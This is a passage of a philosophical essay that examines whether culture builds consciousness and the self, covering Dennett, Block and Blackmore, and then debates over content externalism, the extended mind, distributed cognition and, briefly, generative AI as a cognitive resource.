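Access is the kind of consciousness closest to Dennett's own theory. Dennett had summed up consciousness as "cerebral celebrity", meaning that a content is conscious if it holds on to the brain's resources long enough to affect memory, behaviour and so on. Patients with a condition called blindsight lack this for part of what is in front of them. They say they see nothing there, yet when an experimenter makes them guess, they are often right. The information is in the brain, but they can't simply use it. Block took it as a plain biological fact that some information in a brain is available for use, in dogs as well as people. (He did not mean that it must be available from birth. Teeth are biological too, and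 they come later.)

Block's case on monitoring has aged less well. A child who says her leg hurts is thinking about her own pain, and Block could not seriously believe that a clever child once invented this. He also thought humans have an inborn module for understanding minds, since autism seemed to damage it and a genetic condition called Williams syndrome seemed to spare it. The later false-belief studies in Nicaragua suggest that any such module is less complete than he supposed, but they don't suggest that adults without a shared language couldn't tell when their own legs hurt.

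Block relied partly on mirror tests as evidence of simple self-consciousness. Researchers put a mark on an animal's head without its noticing and then show it a mirror. If it touches the mark while looking at its reflection, it seems to recognize the reflection as its own. Some chimpanzees pass, and children start to pass at around 18 months. Block was most impressed by a result he had heard about from the primatologist Marc Hauser before publication. Cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys with a white tuft on their heads, normally look in a mirror for one to three seconds. After Hauser dyed their tufts pink, green and other bright colours, they stared for 30 to 45 seconds and touched their tufts three times as often.

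Hauser published that result in 1995, but a later attempt to repeat it found no sign that tamarins use a mirror to examine themselves. The Scientist's *Are monkeys self-aware?* calls the 1995 paper controversial and notes that monkeys nearly always fail the test, but reports a new study in which rhesus monkeys passed. National Geographic's *Monkeys in the mirror and the nature of science* describes that study, by Luis Populin of the University of Wisconsin, as possibly the first compelling evidence of its kind.

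Block's argument doesn't need the tamarins, because the chimpanzees are enough. Sceptics have suggested that a chimpanzee may think she is looking at another chimpanzee with a dot on its forehead, and wonder whether she has one too. Block answered that she could not wonder this without thinking about herself. Children's results also fit his point about feet. The age at which children pass depends partly on how their parents raise them, but this affects only when the ability appears.

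The remaining possibility is that culture built sophisticated self-consciousness. Block agreed with Dennett that a mind is less like a single ruler than a federation of parts that sometimes disagree. People need the concept of a federation to think of themselves as one, or as not being one, and that concept comes from culture. But thinking of yourself as the chairman of a department also requires a concept from culture, and nobody would call that a discovery about consciousness.

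Dennett also compared consciousness to money, which, unlike gravity, did not exist until people had some concept of it. He thought that consciousness similarly depends on concepts. Block (1999), in *Ridiculing social constructivism about phenomenal consciousness*, compared it instead to leukaemia, which exists whatever people think. A toothache would still hurt in a society that had no concept of toothache, which suggests that Block chose the better comparison, at least for experience.

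Kurthen, Grunwald and Elger (1999), in *Consciousness as a social construction*, objected to ridicule of the idea that consciousness is socially constructed. They hoped the idea might dissolve the "explanatory gap", the difficulty of explaining why brain processes come with experience at all. That would be a reason to take the idea seriously, but it wouldn't show that the idea is true.

### Dennett's answer

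Dennett replied that Block had assumed what he needed to prove. Block treated experience and access as separate things and asked whether culture could have built each one. Dennett denied that they are separate. An itch that you could not notice, remember or react to in any way would not be an itch *for* you, so no pure experience is left once you take access away. In his view, what Block called experience is only access to unusually rich information.

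Block answered that the problem remains even if the difference is one of degree, because Dennett still has to say which degree culture produced. Rich colour vision is a poor candidate for something culture produced. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words, remember colours in much the same way as English speakers. They also learned new words more easily for typical colours like blue than for in-between ones like greenish blue.

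Dennett's more interesting reply was that a brain does not automatically make information available to the whole animal. Some snakes strike a mouse by sight or by sensing heat, follow it by smell after it runs off, and find its head by touch before swallowing it. A python may search for a mouse by smell even while holding it in its coils. Each of these systems has information about the mouse, but it is hard to say that the snake as a whole does. Dennett proposed that people acquire the connections that snakes lack after birth, in large part through language and dealing with others. He considered a human being who grew up entirely alone, with no mother and no language, and did not find it obvious that such a person's experience would be much like ours.

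Dennett was right to complain that Block offered incredulity instead of an argument. But some of the connections do seem to exist before culture could have supplied them. Newborns who match pictures to sounds by number, for example, must already relate sight to hearing. Dennett's imaginary case doesn't help him much, because a child who grew up with nobody to hold or feed it would be missing a great deal besides culture. Even a terrible outcome would not show that the lack of culture was the cause.

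The claim that culture built the mind holds in a more modest form. Culture helps build some new abilities, such as reading, exact counting and probably reasoning about other people's mistakes, but there is no comparable evidence that it built experience.

### The self as a centre of gravity

Culture may still have built the *sense* of self, and Dennett's idea about this was more persuasive. A chair has a centre of gravity, which lets you predict when it will tip over. But the centre of gravity has no weight or colour, and you would not find it by taking the chair apart. If you stick chewing gum on a jug, its centre of gravity jumps without passing through the points between. Dennett thought that a self is the same sort of abstraction, a "center of narrative gravity". We make sense of a human being's actions by treating them all as the actions of one character, and it is a mistake to look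 for that character among the neurons.

Dennett argues that a self can be a made-up character without another self to invent it. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, exists only because Herman Melville did, but Dennett imagines a machine that writes novels and is, he stipulates, not conscious. It prints the life story of a made-up self, beginning "Call me Gilbert". Dennett then puts the machine on wheels and gives it a camera. If you let this robot out of a locked cupboard, it gives you a note that reads "Thank you. Love, Gilbert." If you hit it with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes a scene in which someone who looks like you hits Gilbert.

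Dennett thinks people resemble this robot more than they like to admit. *The Origins of Selves* (Dennett, 1989) begins with a much simpler kind of self, the organisation that stops a hungry lobster from eating its own body. Humans have this too, but they also tell stories about who they are. They don't plan most of these stories, any more than a spider plans its web, and listeners naturally assume that a single author is behind them. For Dennett, this second kind of self is the product of the stories, "not their source".

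Gilbert does show that a story about a self can be consistent even if there is no self behind it. But he is less like us than Dennett suggests. Dennett stipulates that the robot feels no pain when you hit it, whereas a person hit with a bat is in pain before telling anyone a story about it.

Dennett's comparisons of the self to a centre of gravity and to a fictional character also have different implications. A chair's centre of gravity has a definite position even if nobody works it out, but some questions about a fictional character have no answer. Conan Doyle never mentioned whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about whether he did. Dennett adds that an author can settle such questions later, as John Updike could have done by writing another novel about the early life of his hero Rabbit Angstrom. A real self seems to have parts of both kinds.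 No retelling can change whether the woman on the stalled train promised to be there at half past seven last Tuesday, but whether she is "a punctual person" may be unsettled until she and her friends agree on a story.

The woman learned from other people the idea of punctuality, the word "I" and the habit of explaining herself, so culture has clearly shaped how she thinks of herself. But the events in her story mostly happened to her, so the self, which Dennett calls a "centre of narrative gravity", is not simply a collection of memes, even if he is right that it is an abstraction.

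### Hume, the Buddha and the question of who is fooled

People had looked for an inner self and failed to find one long before anyone wrote about memes. David Hume reported in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that whenever he looked into himself he found only "some particular perception or other", such as heat, shade, love or pain. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions. Buddhist teaching also denies that there is a lasting, unchanging self. In a saying that Blackmore (1999), in *Meme Machines and Consciousness*, attributes to the Buddha, actions and their consequences exist, but the person who acts does not. (The philosopher Derek Parfit counted himself a bundle theorist too.)

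Hume wanted to describe the mind, while Buddhists hope that seeing through the self will relieve suffering. Neither view depends on culture. Hume thought people believe in a lasting self because one perception leads so smoothly to the next that they mistake the series for a single thing. If he was right, a person could make this mistake alone. Hume and the Buddhists therefore support only half of the self claim, the denial of an inner owner.

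An obvious objection is that an illusion needs somebody to have it. If I am wrong to think I have a self, then there is an "I" who is wrong. Dennett raised this objection himself when he mentioned the suggestion that the self is "a myth we keep telling ourselves" and then asked, "A myth we keep telling whom?"

The objection fails against most of what these writers claim. A human being can falsely believe that there is a little controller inside their head, just as a man can falsely believe that he is descended from a duke. In both cases, the person who holds the belief is the one who is mistaken. Blackmore says explicitly that bodies and brains exist, and that brains see, imagine and think. She only denies that there is also a persisting conscious self that receives the results and gives the orders.

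The objection is stronger against the claim that consciousness itself is an illusion, because even a false appearance seems to require experience. Blackmore avoids this problem by using "illusion" to mean something that exists but is not what it seems. Whether experience involves a minimal self is a separate question.

### Blackmore's selfplex

If there is no inner owner, we need to explain why nearly everybody believes in one. Blackmore answers that the belief helps memes spread. She uses the term "selfplex" for the group of memes that makes up a person's idea of being a self.

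Many animals have an image of their own body, and monkeys and apes need some sense of who is who in their group. The sense of self starts from these abilities, which are not memes. Children then learn the word "I" and use it often by about age three. According to Blackmore (2003), in *Consciousness in meme machines*, they need it at first to distinguish one body from another, but soon they are saying "I think", "I want" and "that's mine", as if something inside them did the thinking and owning.

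Once this way of talking exists, other memes can benefit from it. Blackmore claims that saying "I believe *x*" is more likely to get *x* copied than simply saying *x*, because people argue for beliefs they regard as their own. Plans work the same way. Someone who has decided to go to Bali collects brochures, reads books and buys pictures, which helps spread memes about Bali. Memes attached to the word "I" therefore spread better than others, and more of them gather around it. People also describe themselves as friendly, punctual or disobedient, and take these words to describe an inner "me" rather than a body that behaves in certain ways. The result is a detailed but false idea of someone inside who has the opinions and makes the decisions.

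The step about "I believe *x*" matters most, and it should be testable. Researchers could give people the same statements with and without "I believe" and see which survive best as they pass from person to person, much as Scott-Phillips did with drawings. Blackmore cites no experiment of this kind. There is some reason to expect that, contrary to her argument, the statements without "I believe" would spread better. "I believe the train leaves at nine" sounds less confident than "the train leaves at nine", so a listener in a hurry would be more likely to pass on the second.

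She does cite experiments against the idea of a conscious controller. Benjamin Libet asked people to flex their wrists whenever they liked and to note the position of a moving spot on a clock face when they decided to move. Brain activity that prepares for movement began more than 300 milliseconds before the decision they reported. Researchers disagree about what this means, and Libet himself thought consciousness could still veto the action. The timing of a wrist movement is evidence about how decisions happen, but not about whether memes are responsible for the belief that a self makes them.

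Even if the words "I believe" did help ideas to spread, this might be a side effect. Blackmore argues in *Dismantling the selfplex* that memes better explain our false sense of self, because it has no obvious benefit for survival and reproduction and may even reduce them. But the woman on the train could not keep her promise unless she thought of herself today as the same person who made it last Tuesday, and people who keep their promises are more likely to get help when they need it. The selfplex theory also requires beliefs to be replicators, which is doubtful for any belief that people mostly reconstruct.

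Blackmore concluded that machines able to imitate would acquire the same illusion. A robot that copied people would pick up the word "I", start to attribute beliefs and desires to it, and end up, as Blackmore puts it, as deluded as we are. Robots that copied one another might develop languages and selves of their own. The claim about language had some support by 2003, because Luc Steels and others had built robots that played imitation games and came to agree on sounds for the coloured shapes in front of them. Nobody had shown that such robots would invent a word for "I". Blackmore expected that they would, but called it an open question. Her inference also depends on her theory of the human case. A machine that copied human speech would produce sentences about an inner self, as Gilbert did, but this would not show that the machine believed them.

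### Is the illusion harmful?

Dennett called the self a "benign user illusion". The phrase comes from computer design. The folders and wastebasket on a screen make a computer much easier to use, though there are no little folders inside the machine. Similarly, the idea of a single self in charge gives people a simple way to deal with a very complicated brain.

In *Memes and the malign user illusion*, Blackmore (2000) calls the illusion of a self "arguably the root of all human suffering". She argues elsewhere that the self always wants more, worries about being rejected, and is disappointed when it isn't famous. This is a plausible explanation of envy and wounded pride, but a much less plausible one of grief or the pain of a broken leg. A mother whose child has died doesn't grieve because she believes in an inner self, and a dog with a broken leg suffers without knowing the word "I". Blackmore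 and Dennett could both be partly right, since a belief in the self that helps people keep their promises may also make them worry.

Dennett and Blackmore also disagree about consciousness. If consciousness is a complex of memes, as Dennett held, a person who lost all their memes would stop being conscious. Blackmore suggests that memes only distort a consciousness that would exist without them, and proposes meditation as a way to test this. Meditators practise letting go of words, opinions and plans while still noticing sights and sounds, which she describes as weeding out memes. Long-term meditators often report that the sense of being a separate self disappears, while experience continues and may become more vivid.

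Blackmore admits that it is "a big 'if'" whether this counts as consciousness without memes. One difficulty is that meditation is itself a meme by her definition, since people learn it from teachers. Many of those teachers belong to traditions that hold that the self is an illusion, so their students know what they are supposed to find. People also need practice to describe even an ordinary moment of experience accurately, and there is no obvious reason the absence of a self should be easier.

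The method also has trouble producing evidence for Dennett's view. Blackmore allows that consciousness might cease if meditators went deep enough to dismantle the selfplex completely. But they would come round with only a gap in their memory, as after dreamless sleep, so anyone who could describe an experience would have stayed conscious.

A quiet mind still has its memes. A woman who meditates for an hour can speak, read and do long division as soon as she gets up, so meditating hasn't undone what learning did to her brain. Dennett claimed that this learning made her conscious. Newborn babies come much closer to having no memes, but they can't tell anyone what their experience is like.

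## Where does a mind end?

Even if culture helped build a person's abilities, they could all now be inside her head. But according to the boundary claim, part of her mind may be outside her body, in other people, tools and institutions.

Philosophers have defended two theses that sound like the boundary claim, but only one of them, the extended mind, supports it. This is the thesis that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mental processes. The other, content externalism, is the thesis that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical and social surroundings. It concerns what gives a thought its meaning rather than where the thinking happens.

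### Arthritis in the thigh

The best-known argument that other people help to fix the meaning of our thoughts comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who published it in 1979. It has three steps:

1. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that it is painful and that he has had it in his wrists for years. One day he wakes with a pain in his thigh and comes to believe that his arthritis has spread there. He doesn't know that arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. When his doctor tells him, he accepts that he was wrong.
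2. Now imagine the same man in a community where doctors and everybody else use the word "arthritis" more broadly, for a group of ailments that includes his thigh pain. His body and his past are just the same. He has felt the same aches and heard the same sounds.
3. In the imagined community, he is right about his thigh. But he isn't thinking about arthritis, because nobody he learned the word from used it for that disease.

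Philosophers now often call this man Alf, according to Segal's *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*. His brain is the same in both communities but his thoughts are different, so what he thinks must depend partly on how other people use a word.

Burge built on Hilary Putnam, who described a "division of linguistic labour" in 1975. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he relied on people who could. *Other Bodies* applies the same idea to thoughts, which can depend on the thinker's physical surroundings or on what other people specify about those surroundings. The woman on the stalled train probably doesn't know how laboratories keep official time, but her thought about half past seven is still about official time, and she will be late if her watch is slow.

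Alf accepts the doctor's correction instead of saying that he meant something else by "arthritis," which suggests that he was trying to think about the same disease as everyone else. This counts against the objection that he has a private notion of arthritis, one that covers thighs, and that his belief is true of that. McKinsey argues that even the proper conclusion from Burge's case poses no serious problem for individualism, the view that a person's thoughts depend only on the person. The dispute is still open. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists.

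Even if Burge is right, Alf's thinking could still take place entirely inside his head. A lottery ticket in a man's wallet can become a winner when somebody draws the numbers in another city, without ever leaving the wallet. Similarly, Alf's neighbours help to settle what his thought is about without doing any of the thinking. His brain goes through the same steps in both communities, and he says the same words to the doctor.

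### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that thinking itself can happen partly outside the head. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in your head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to find the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shapes instead, we would count that as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be different.

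"The Extended Mind" proposes what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of our thinking when it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers's most famous example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was available in her memory. The address in Otto's notebook was just as available to him. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked, and that part of it was in the notebook.

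Clark and Chalmers then imagine a twin of Otto who is identical to him from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin believes the museum is on 51st Street and walks there, so the notebook affects what he does now. Alf, by contrast, behaves the same way in both communities, because the history of the word "arthritis" affects only what his thoughts are about.

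Clark and Chalmers did not want every book in the library to count as part of a reader's mind, so they pointed out that Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it would be relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. If the woman on the train typed her appointments into her phone, checks it before going anywhere and never doubts it, her calendar is quite a good candidate for being part of her mind, unlike a web page she has never read.

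They also suggested that another person could do what the notebook does. In an unusually close couple, one partner might have such easy access to the other's memory, and trust it so much, that it held some of the first partner's beliefs. They thought a waiter might even hold a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals. They did not claim that conscious experience spreads in this way, but they concluded that Otto himself is partly outside his body, and that interfering with a person's surroundings might therefore sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

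### The pencil objection

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa argue that two things can constantly affect each other without one being part of the other. For example, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the inference that something connected to a thinker is therefore part of the thinker, and consider it the most common mistake in writing about the extended mind.

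Adams and Aizawa argue that to decide what belongs to a mind, we need to know what makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning does not come from a convention. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to use them, whereas nobody had to agree on what the states of Inga's brain mean. Clark objected that people can think by picturing overlapping circles, where the overlap represents, by convention, the members two groups share. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention gives *drawn* circles their meaning, and that a mental picture of them might get its meaning in another way. People could not picture cars before cars were invented either, but that historical fact does not explain what gives the mental picture its meaning.

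They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as thinking, so their proposal can't settle the matter. They also accept that a mind could extend beyond the head in principle. They think that human minds, as a matter of fact, don't. (Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both of their main criticisms.)

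The pencil joke is a fair objection to arguing from coupling alone, but Clark and Chalmers also argued from the job the notebook does. A nerve is coupled to a muscle without doing the muscle's job, whereas Otto's notebook does at least part of the job of a memory. The disagreement is therefore about how similar the notebook's job has to be to that of a memory.

Inga's memory and Otto's notebook are not very similar in detail. Adams and Aizawa point out that memory follows psychological laws that tools don't. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it than if they read it, but ink lasts equally well in both cases. Memories also connect with each other in a way that notes don't. If Inga hears on the radio that 53rd Street is flooded, she may at once worry about the museum. Otto won't worry until he next looks up the address. These differences matter to a psychologist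 who studies memory, but not to someone who only wants to explain why both of them walked to 53rd Street.

### Part of the mind, or something it uses?

The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a more modest account of Otto in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He distinguishes the extended mind from what he calls embedded cognition, in which a person's thinking stays inside the body but depends heavily on things outside it. Suppose your best friend is the only other person in a room. To turn and speak to her, you only need to look for something alive, without a detailed mental picture of the room or her face. Your surroundings make the task easier, and we can explain this without calling the room part of your mind.

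Rupert thinks embedded cognition explains the same facts as the extended mind with less change to our existing views, so we should prefer it unless the extended mind explains something more. He also rejects the argument that a person's surroundings must be part of their thinking if we can't understand the thinking without them. You can't fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

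Rupert also worries about what psychologists would be left to study. A girl might do sums on her fingers on Monday, with a pencil on Tuesday and with her brother on Wednesday. If each combination is a separate thinking system, most such systems last a few minutes, and it is hard to say who got better at arithmetic over the year. The obvious answer is the girl, who was there on all three days. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, Rupert's later book treats the "relatively durable cognitive system" as the most plausible dividing line between what is cognitive and what is not.

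This argument is convincing for borrowed pencils, but less so for Otto. His notebook goes everywhere with him and may last for years, so a psychologist explaining how he manages would have good reason to study him and the notebook together. Rupert can reply that a doctor would also study a diabetic together with her insulin pump, without concluding that the pump is part of her. But some people might say that a pacemaker is part of the person who has it, and it isn't obvious what would prove them wrong.

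### How a ship's crew finds its position

The extended mind thesis starts with one person and adds external things to their mind. Researchers who study distributed cognition start with a group and its instruments, and ask how the work of thinking is divided among them.

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how a team of sailors navigates a US Navy ship. When the ship is near land, a sailor on each side looks at landmarks through a sight mounted on a compass and reads off their directions. They report these by telephone to a third sailor, who writes them in a log, and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart. If a lighthouse is due north of the ship and a water tower is due east, the ship must be where a line running south from the lighthouse meets a line running west from the tower. A third landmark provides a check. The team repeats this every few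 minutes. No single sailor needs to both see the landmarks and know how to plot the ship's position.

When the ship's main compass failed, the crew had to correct every reading by arithmetic. They tried several ways of sharing the calculations and eventually settled into an efficient one that none of them had planned.

Hutchins argued that a crew can remember, perceive and test hypotheses as a unit, and that some of these states belong to no single member. Rupert is willing to grant that groups compute things, but says that "many of us, quite rightly, lose our bearings" over whether groups have mental states.

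A group can produce an orderly result without having a group mind. *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory* (2014) discusses road traffic, where each driver can reason flexibly about a route while the overall pattern is much like the behaviour of social insects. A traffic jam can last for an hour while every car in it is replaced, so it fits the comparison with an eddy well, but nobody thinks it has a mind. The crew is more like a mind, because its members pass each other information and together answer a question. But Hutchins's evidence concerns the crew as a whole, and doesn't show that the mind of the sailor at the chart extends through his shipmates to the lighthouse they see.

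### Does a court think for the judge?

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher wants to extend individual minds much further. In *The socially extended mind*, he describes legal systems, research practices and similar arrangements as "mental institutions". A contract, for example, records a decision two people made together in a form both can use later.

Gallagher imagines that a woman called Alexis has to judge whether a claim is legitimate. In one version, she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness. In another, experts tell her which questions to consider. In a third, they also give her the possible answers and the rules for choosing among them. Alexis has less to work out in each successive version, and Gallagher says the legal system is doing the rest. Even in the first version, someone else collected the evidence and set her the task.

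Gallagher drops the condition that a person must automatically trust an outside resource. Courts depend on people questioning what they hear, and he sees no reason why thinking that involves criticism should count for less. But he doesn't count every influence on a judge as part of the judgment. He cites a study in which the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero during a session, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. He considers hunger merely a cause, because a judge could reach the same judgment without it. He includes rules of evidence in the judgment because nobody could reach a *legal* judgment without them.

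This last step confuses what a thought means with where it happens. The rules help make Alexis's decision a legal judgment, just as doctors' use of "arthritis" helps make Alf's belief a belief about arthritis. In both cases other people settle what kind of thought it is, but it doesn't follow that they are doing the thinking. Gallagher's three versions of the task are better evidence, because there the experts do some of Alexis's work. But Rupert could describe this work as help that Alexis receives.

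Gallagher answers the worry that minds would then include almost everything by counting an institution only while somebody is actively working with it. But he applies this test generously. When a farmer follows the local custom of building fences to keep his cattle from straying, Gallagher counts the farmer's engagement with the custom as part of his thinking, though not his handling of the poles and wire. The farmer, however, learned the custom from his neighbours and now knows it himself, so calling this an extended mind seems to restate the origin claim as a claim about where minds are. Merritt, Varga and Tollefsen (2013), in *The Devil's in the details*, similarly ask for an account of how the parts of an institution link up locally before anyone concludes that something as abstract as "the legal system" constitutes a mind.

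### What couples remember together

Clark and Chalmers's suggestion about close couples is easier to test. The psychologist Daniel Wegner had already proposed that couples have a "transactive memory", in which each partner remembers some kinds of things and knows which kinds the other remembers. For example, if one partner pays the bills and knows when they are due, the other only needs to know whom to ask.

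Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Half of the pairs were real couples, and the others were a man and a woman from different couples. Each pair studied 64 facts in seven categories, such as food, history and television, without talking. The researchers told some pairs which partner should remember which categories and gave the rest no such instructions. The pairs expected to recall the facts together, but after five minutes on a jigsaw, each person wrote down alone what they could remember. The table gives the average number of facts that at least one member of the pair recalled.

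| | Categories not assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

(The paper prints two slightly different sets of averages for the strangers. These are the ones that fit the individual scores better.)

Real couples remembered more facts than pairs of strangers when no categories were assigned, though this difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test. When categories were assigned, couples remembered nearly eight fewer facts, a much firmer result. Wegner and colleagues argued that the assigned categories interfered with an arrangement the couples already had. Such interference is a standard sign that a single person's memory is organised, so finding it in couples looks like good evidence for a shared memory.

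But a rough calculation from the average individual scores shows no sign that couples split up the work. They did better than the strangers because each partner remembered more. Without assigned categories, each partner in a real couple recalled 18.9 facts on average, or 37.8 for the two of them. Since they recalled 31.4 different facts, about 6.4 must have been on both lists. Two people who each recalled 18.9 of the 64 facts at random would overlap on about 5.6, and partners who had divided the list between them should have overlapped on fewer than that. The strangers also overlapped on about 0.8 more facts than chance would predict, probably because some facts were easy for everyone.

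Wegner and colleagues themselves concluded that the effect of assigning categories occurred mainly within individuals. In a small follow-up analysis, people in real couples fell furthest behind strangers on facts that were in their own area of expertise and had also been assigned to them. They recalled 17 per cent of these, against 28 per cent for strangers. The researchers compared this to a tennis stroke that goes wrong when the player starts to analyse it. This is a fact about people in relationships, but it doesn't show that any memory was located in the pair.

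The partners in the experiment also could not talk while they were remembering, and that kind of exchange matters most for the extended mind. *Long married couples recall their wedding day* describes a study in which spouses recalled their wedding separately, then talked through it together a week later. The joint versions included many details that neither had mentioned before. People often remember new details on a second attempt even when alone, so the conversation may not explain all of them. But if it did help, the couples would fit Clark and Chalmers's description better than the dating students do, since each spouse would be using the other to remember.

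### Feeling that you understand because others do

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested a wider form of sharing, in which people treat what their society knows as their own knowledge. They call this the "community of knowledge". In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), they described invented discoveries, such as a new kind of glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain, without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. Everyone then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

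Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon. In the first, with 69 people, ratings averaged 2.42 if scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 if they didn't. The second, with 106 people, added a version in which scientists understood it but had to keep their explanation secret. The averages were 1.93 for open knowledge, 1.77 for secret knowledge and 1.63 for no knowledge. In the third, with 244 people, the same effect appeared whether the phenomenon was supposedly easy or hard to understand, so the participants were probably not just rating how understandable it was. In the fourth, 257 people read even shorter descriptions, with a reminder that a description is not an explanation, and the averages were 2.10 and 1.90.

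The effect is small, since most people gave low ratings whatever they had read. It does seem to hold across cultures, because Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found it in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

These results show that people don't clearly separate their own knowledge from other people's, which is compatible with their knowledge ending at the skull. The result with secret knowledge does match one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind, since people felt they understood more only when they could in principle get at the explanation. But the participants could not have explained the glowing rock or predicted what it would do. Otto can use his notebook to get to the museum, while the scientists' knowledge only made these people slightly more confident. Sloman treats the feeling of understanding as a mistake, and his book with Philip Fernbach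 on the subject is called *The Knowledge Illusion*. If the scientists' understanding really were part of the participants' minds, the feeling would not have been a mistake.

### A commander's mind in a soldier's head

The writer Kevin Simler goes further than any of these researchers. In his 2014 essay *Your Oddly-Shaped Mind*, he imagines an officer who has spent months training his troops to follow every command. When the officer shouts "Cease fire!", the soldiers can't help hearing and understanding him, and their training makes them likely to obey. Simler suggests it is as reasonable to say that a sliver of the officer's mind is located in each soldier's brain, "like an outpost in a foreign land", as to say that his mind stops at his own skull.

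Clark and Chalmers's conditions don't support counting the soldiers in Simler's example as part of the officer's mind. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he gets information from it and trusts what he finds. The officer isn't consulting his soldiers about anything. If anyone in the example automatically trusts an outside source, the soldiers do, so by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning the officer would be part of their minds. The officer controls the soldiers, but control doesn't make one thing part of another, just as a dog doesn't become part of a shepherd's mind when he trains it to lie down at a whistle.

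Suppose the officer is also killed and another takes over. The soldiers stop firing when the new officer shouts, because they learned to obey a command and a rank. Either the outpost is now part of the new officer's mind, though he had no part in training the soldiers, or it was never part of any mind but theirs. The second answer is much more natural.

Simler says that military law supports his view because it holds the officer, not the soldier, responsible for a criminal order. This is not generally true. At least since the Nuremberg trials, courts have usually refused to excuse soldiers who obeyed a plainly criminal order.

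Simler's more personal example is a "voice" in his head that objects when he is about to waste food or money. He thinks of it as his mother's, because she put it there through years of rewards and punishments, and he suggests that it may belong to both of them. But his mother can't consult the voice and doesn't know when he hears it. If she stopped valuing thrift, the voice would still object to waste. It is hers in the sense that it came from her, which makes it a good example of the origin claim. Mead would have called it part of Simler's "me".

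Simler also compares a person's influence on other brains to a beaver's dam, which Dawkins counted as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype". Dawkins meant that a beaver's genes affect its dam as well as its teeth, so natural selection can improve both. He did not mean that the dam is part of the beaver itself.

Simler's general argument in these examples is that where we draw the line between a mind and the rest of the world is largely a matter of taste, because we can't find a sharp one. But there is no sharp line between day and night either, and noon is still day. The officer example shows that it is absurd to extend a mind to everything it controls, but this doesn't count against Clark and Chalmers, who asked for more than control. An aide who always knows where every unit is, and whom the officer consults without hesitation, would be a better military example of their view.

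### Notebooks that write back

Most of this debate concerned resources that store what someone put into them. A chatbot composes an answer that its user may never have seen, so it fails Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, that the user has already accepted the information. A careful user won't trust the answer automatically either. *The synthetic position* argues that a language model in conversation is more like another speaker than an external store. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for writing and drawing with generative AI, between a person's own intentions and the tools that extend those intentions. It also considers the risk that people's creative abilities will atrophy.

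*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* favors distributed cognition because it lets researchers ask how the work is divided without deciding whose mind the software belongs to. Clark still thinks of people as extending into their tools, and doesn't regard this as good or bad in itself. But he told New Scientist that people who rely on generative AI and other online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable. This is a sensible worry whether or not the services are part of anyone's mind.

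### What could decide between extension and scaffolding?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny defends an alternative in *Minds* (2010), that tools for thinking are scaffolding, meaning outside support that a mind depends on but that isn't part of it. Many animals, such as beavers, change their surroundings in ways that make life easier. Sterelny argues that humans do this for thinking, by making maps, calendars and number systems and teaching their children to use them. He compares this to cooking. Humans have small teeth and short guts because we soften our food before eating it, but we don't usually count saucepans as part of the digestive system.

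Sterelny treats cases like Otto's as one extreme of scaffolding, in which a resource is highly reliable, closely fitted to one person, and used by nobody else. He doesn't say that the extended mind is false, but most of the resources that matter are not like this. A whole society shares its number system, for example, and each generation passes it on to the next.

Sharing also creates a problem for the condition of automatic trust. Other people can tamper with a public notice or lie in answer to a question, so anyone who depends on such things has to be on guard. Parsell (2006) accepts this, but replies that guarding needn't take attention. It can be a habit, or the surroundings can provide the protection, as when Otto keeps his notebook in a locked drawer. This works for a notebook, but it is less clear how it would work for a newspaper.

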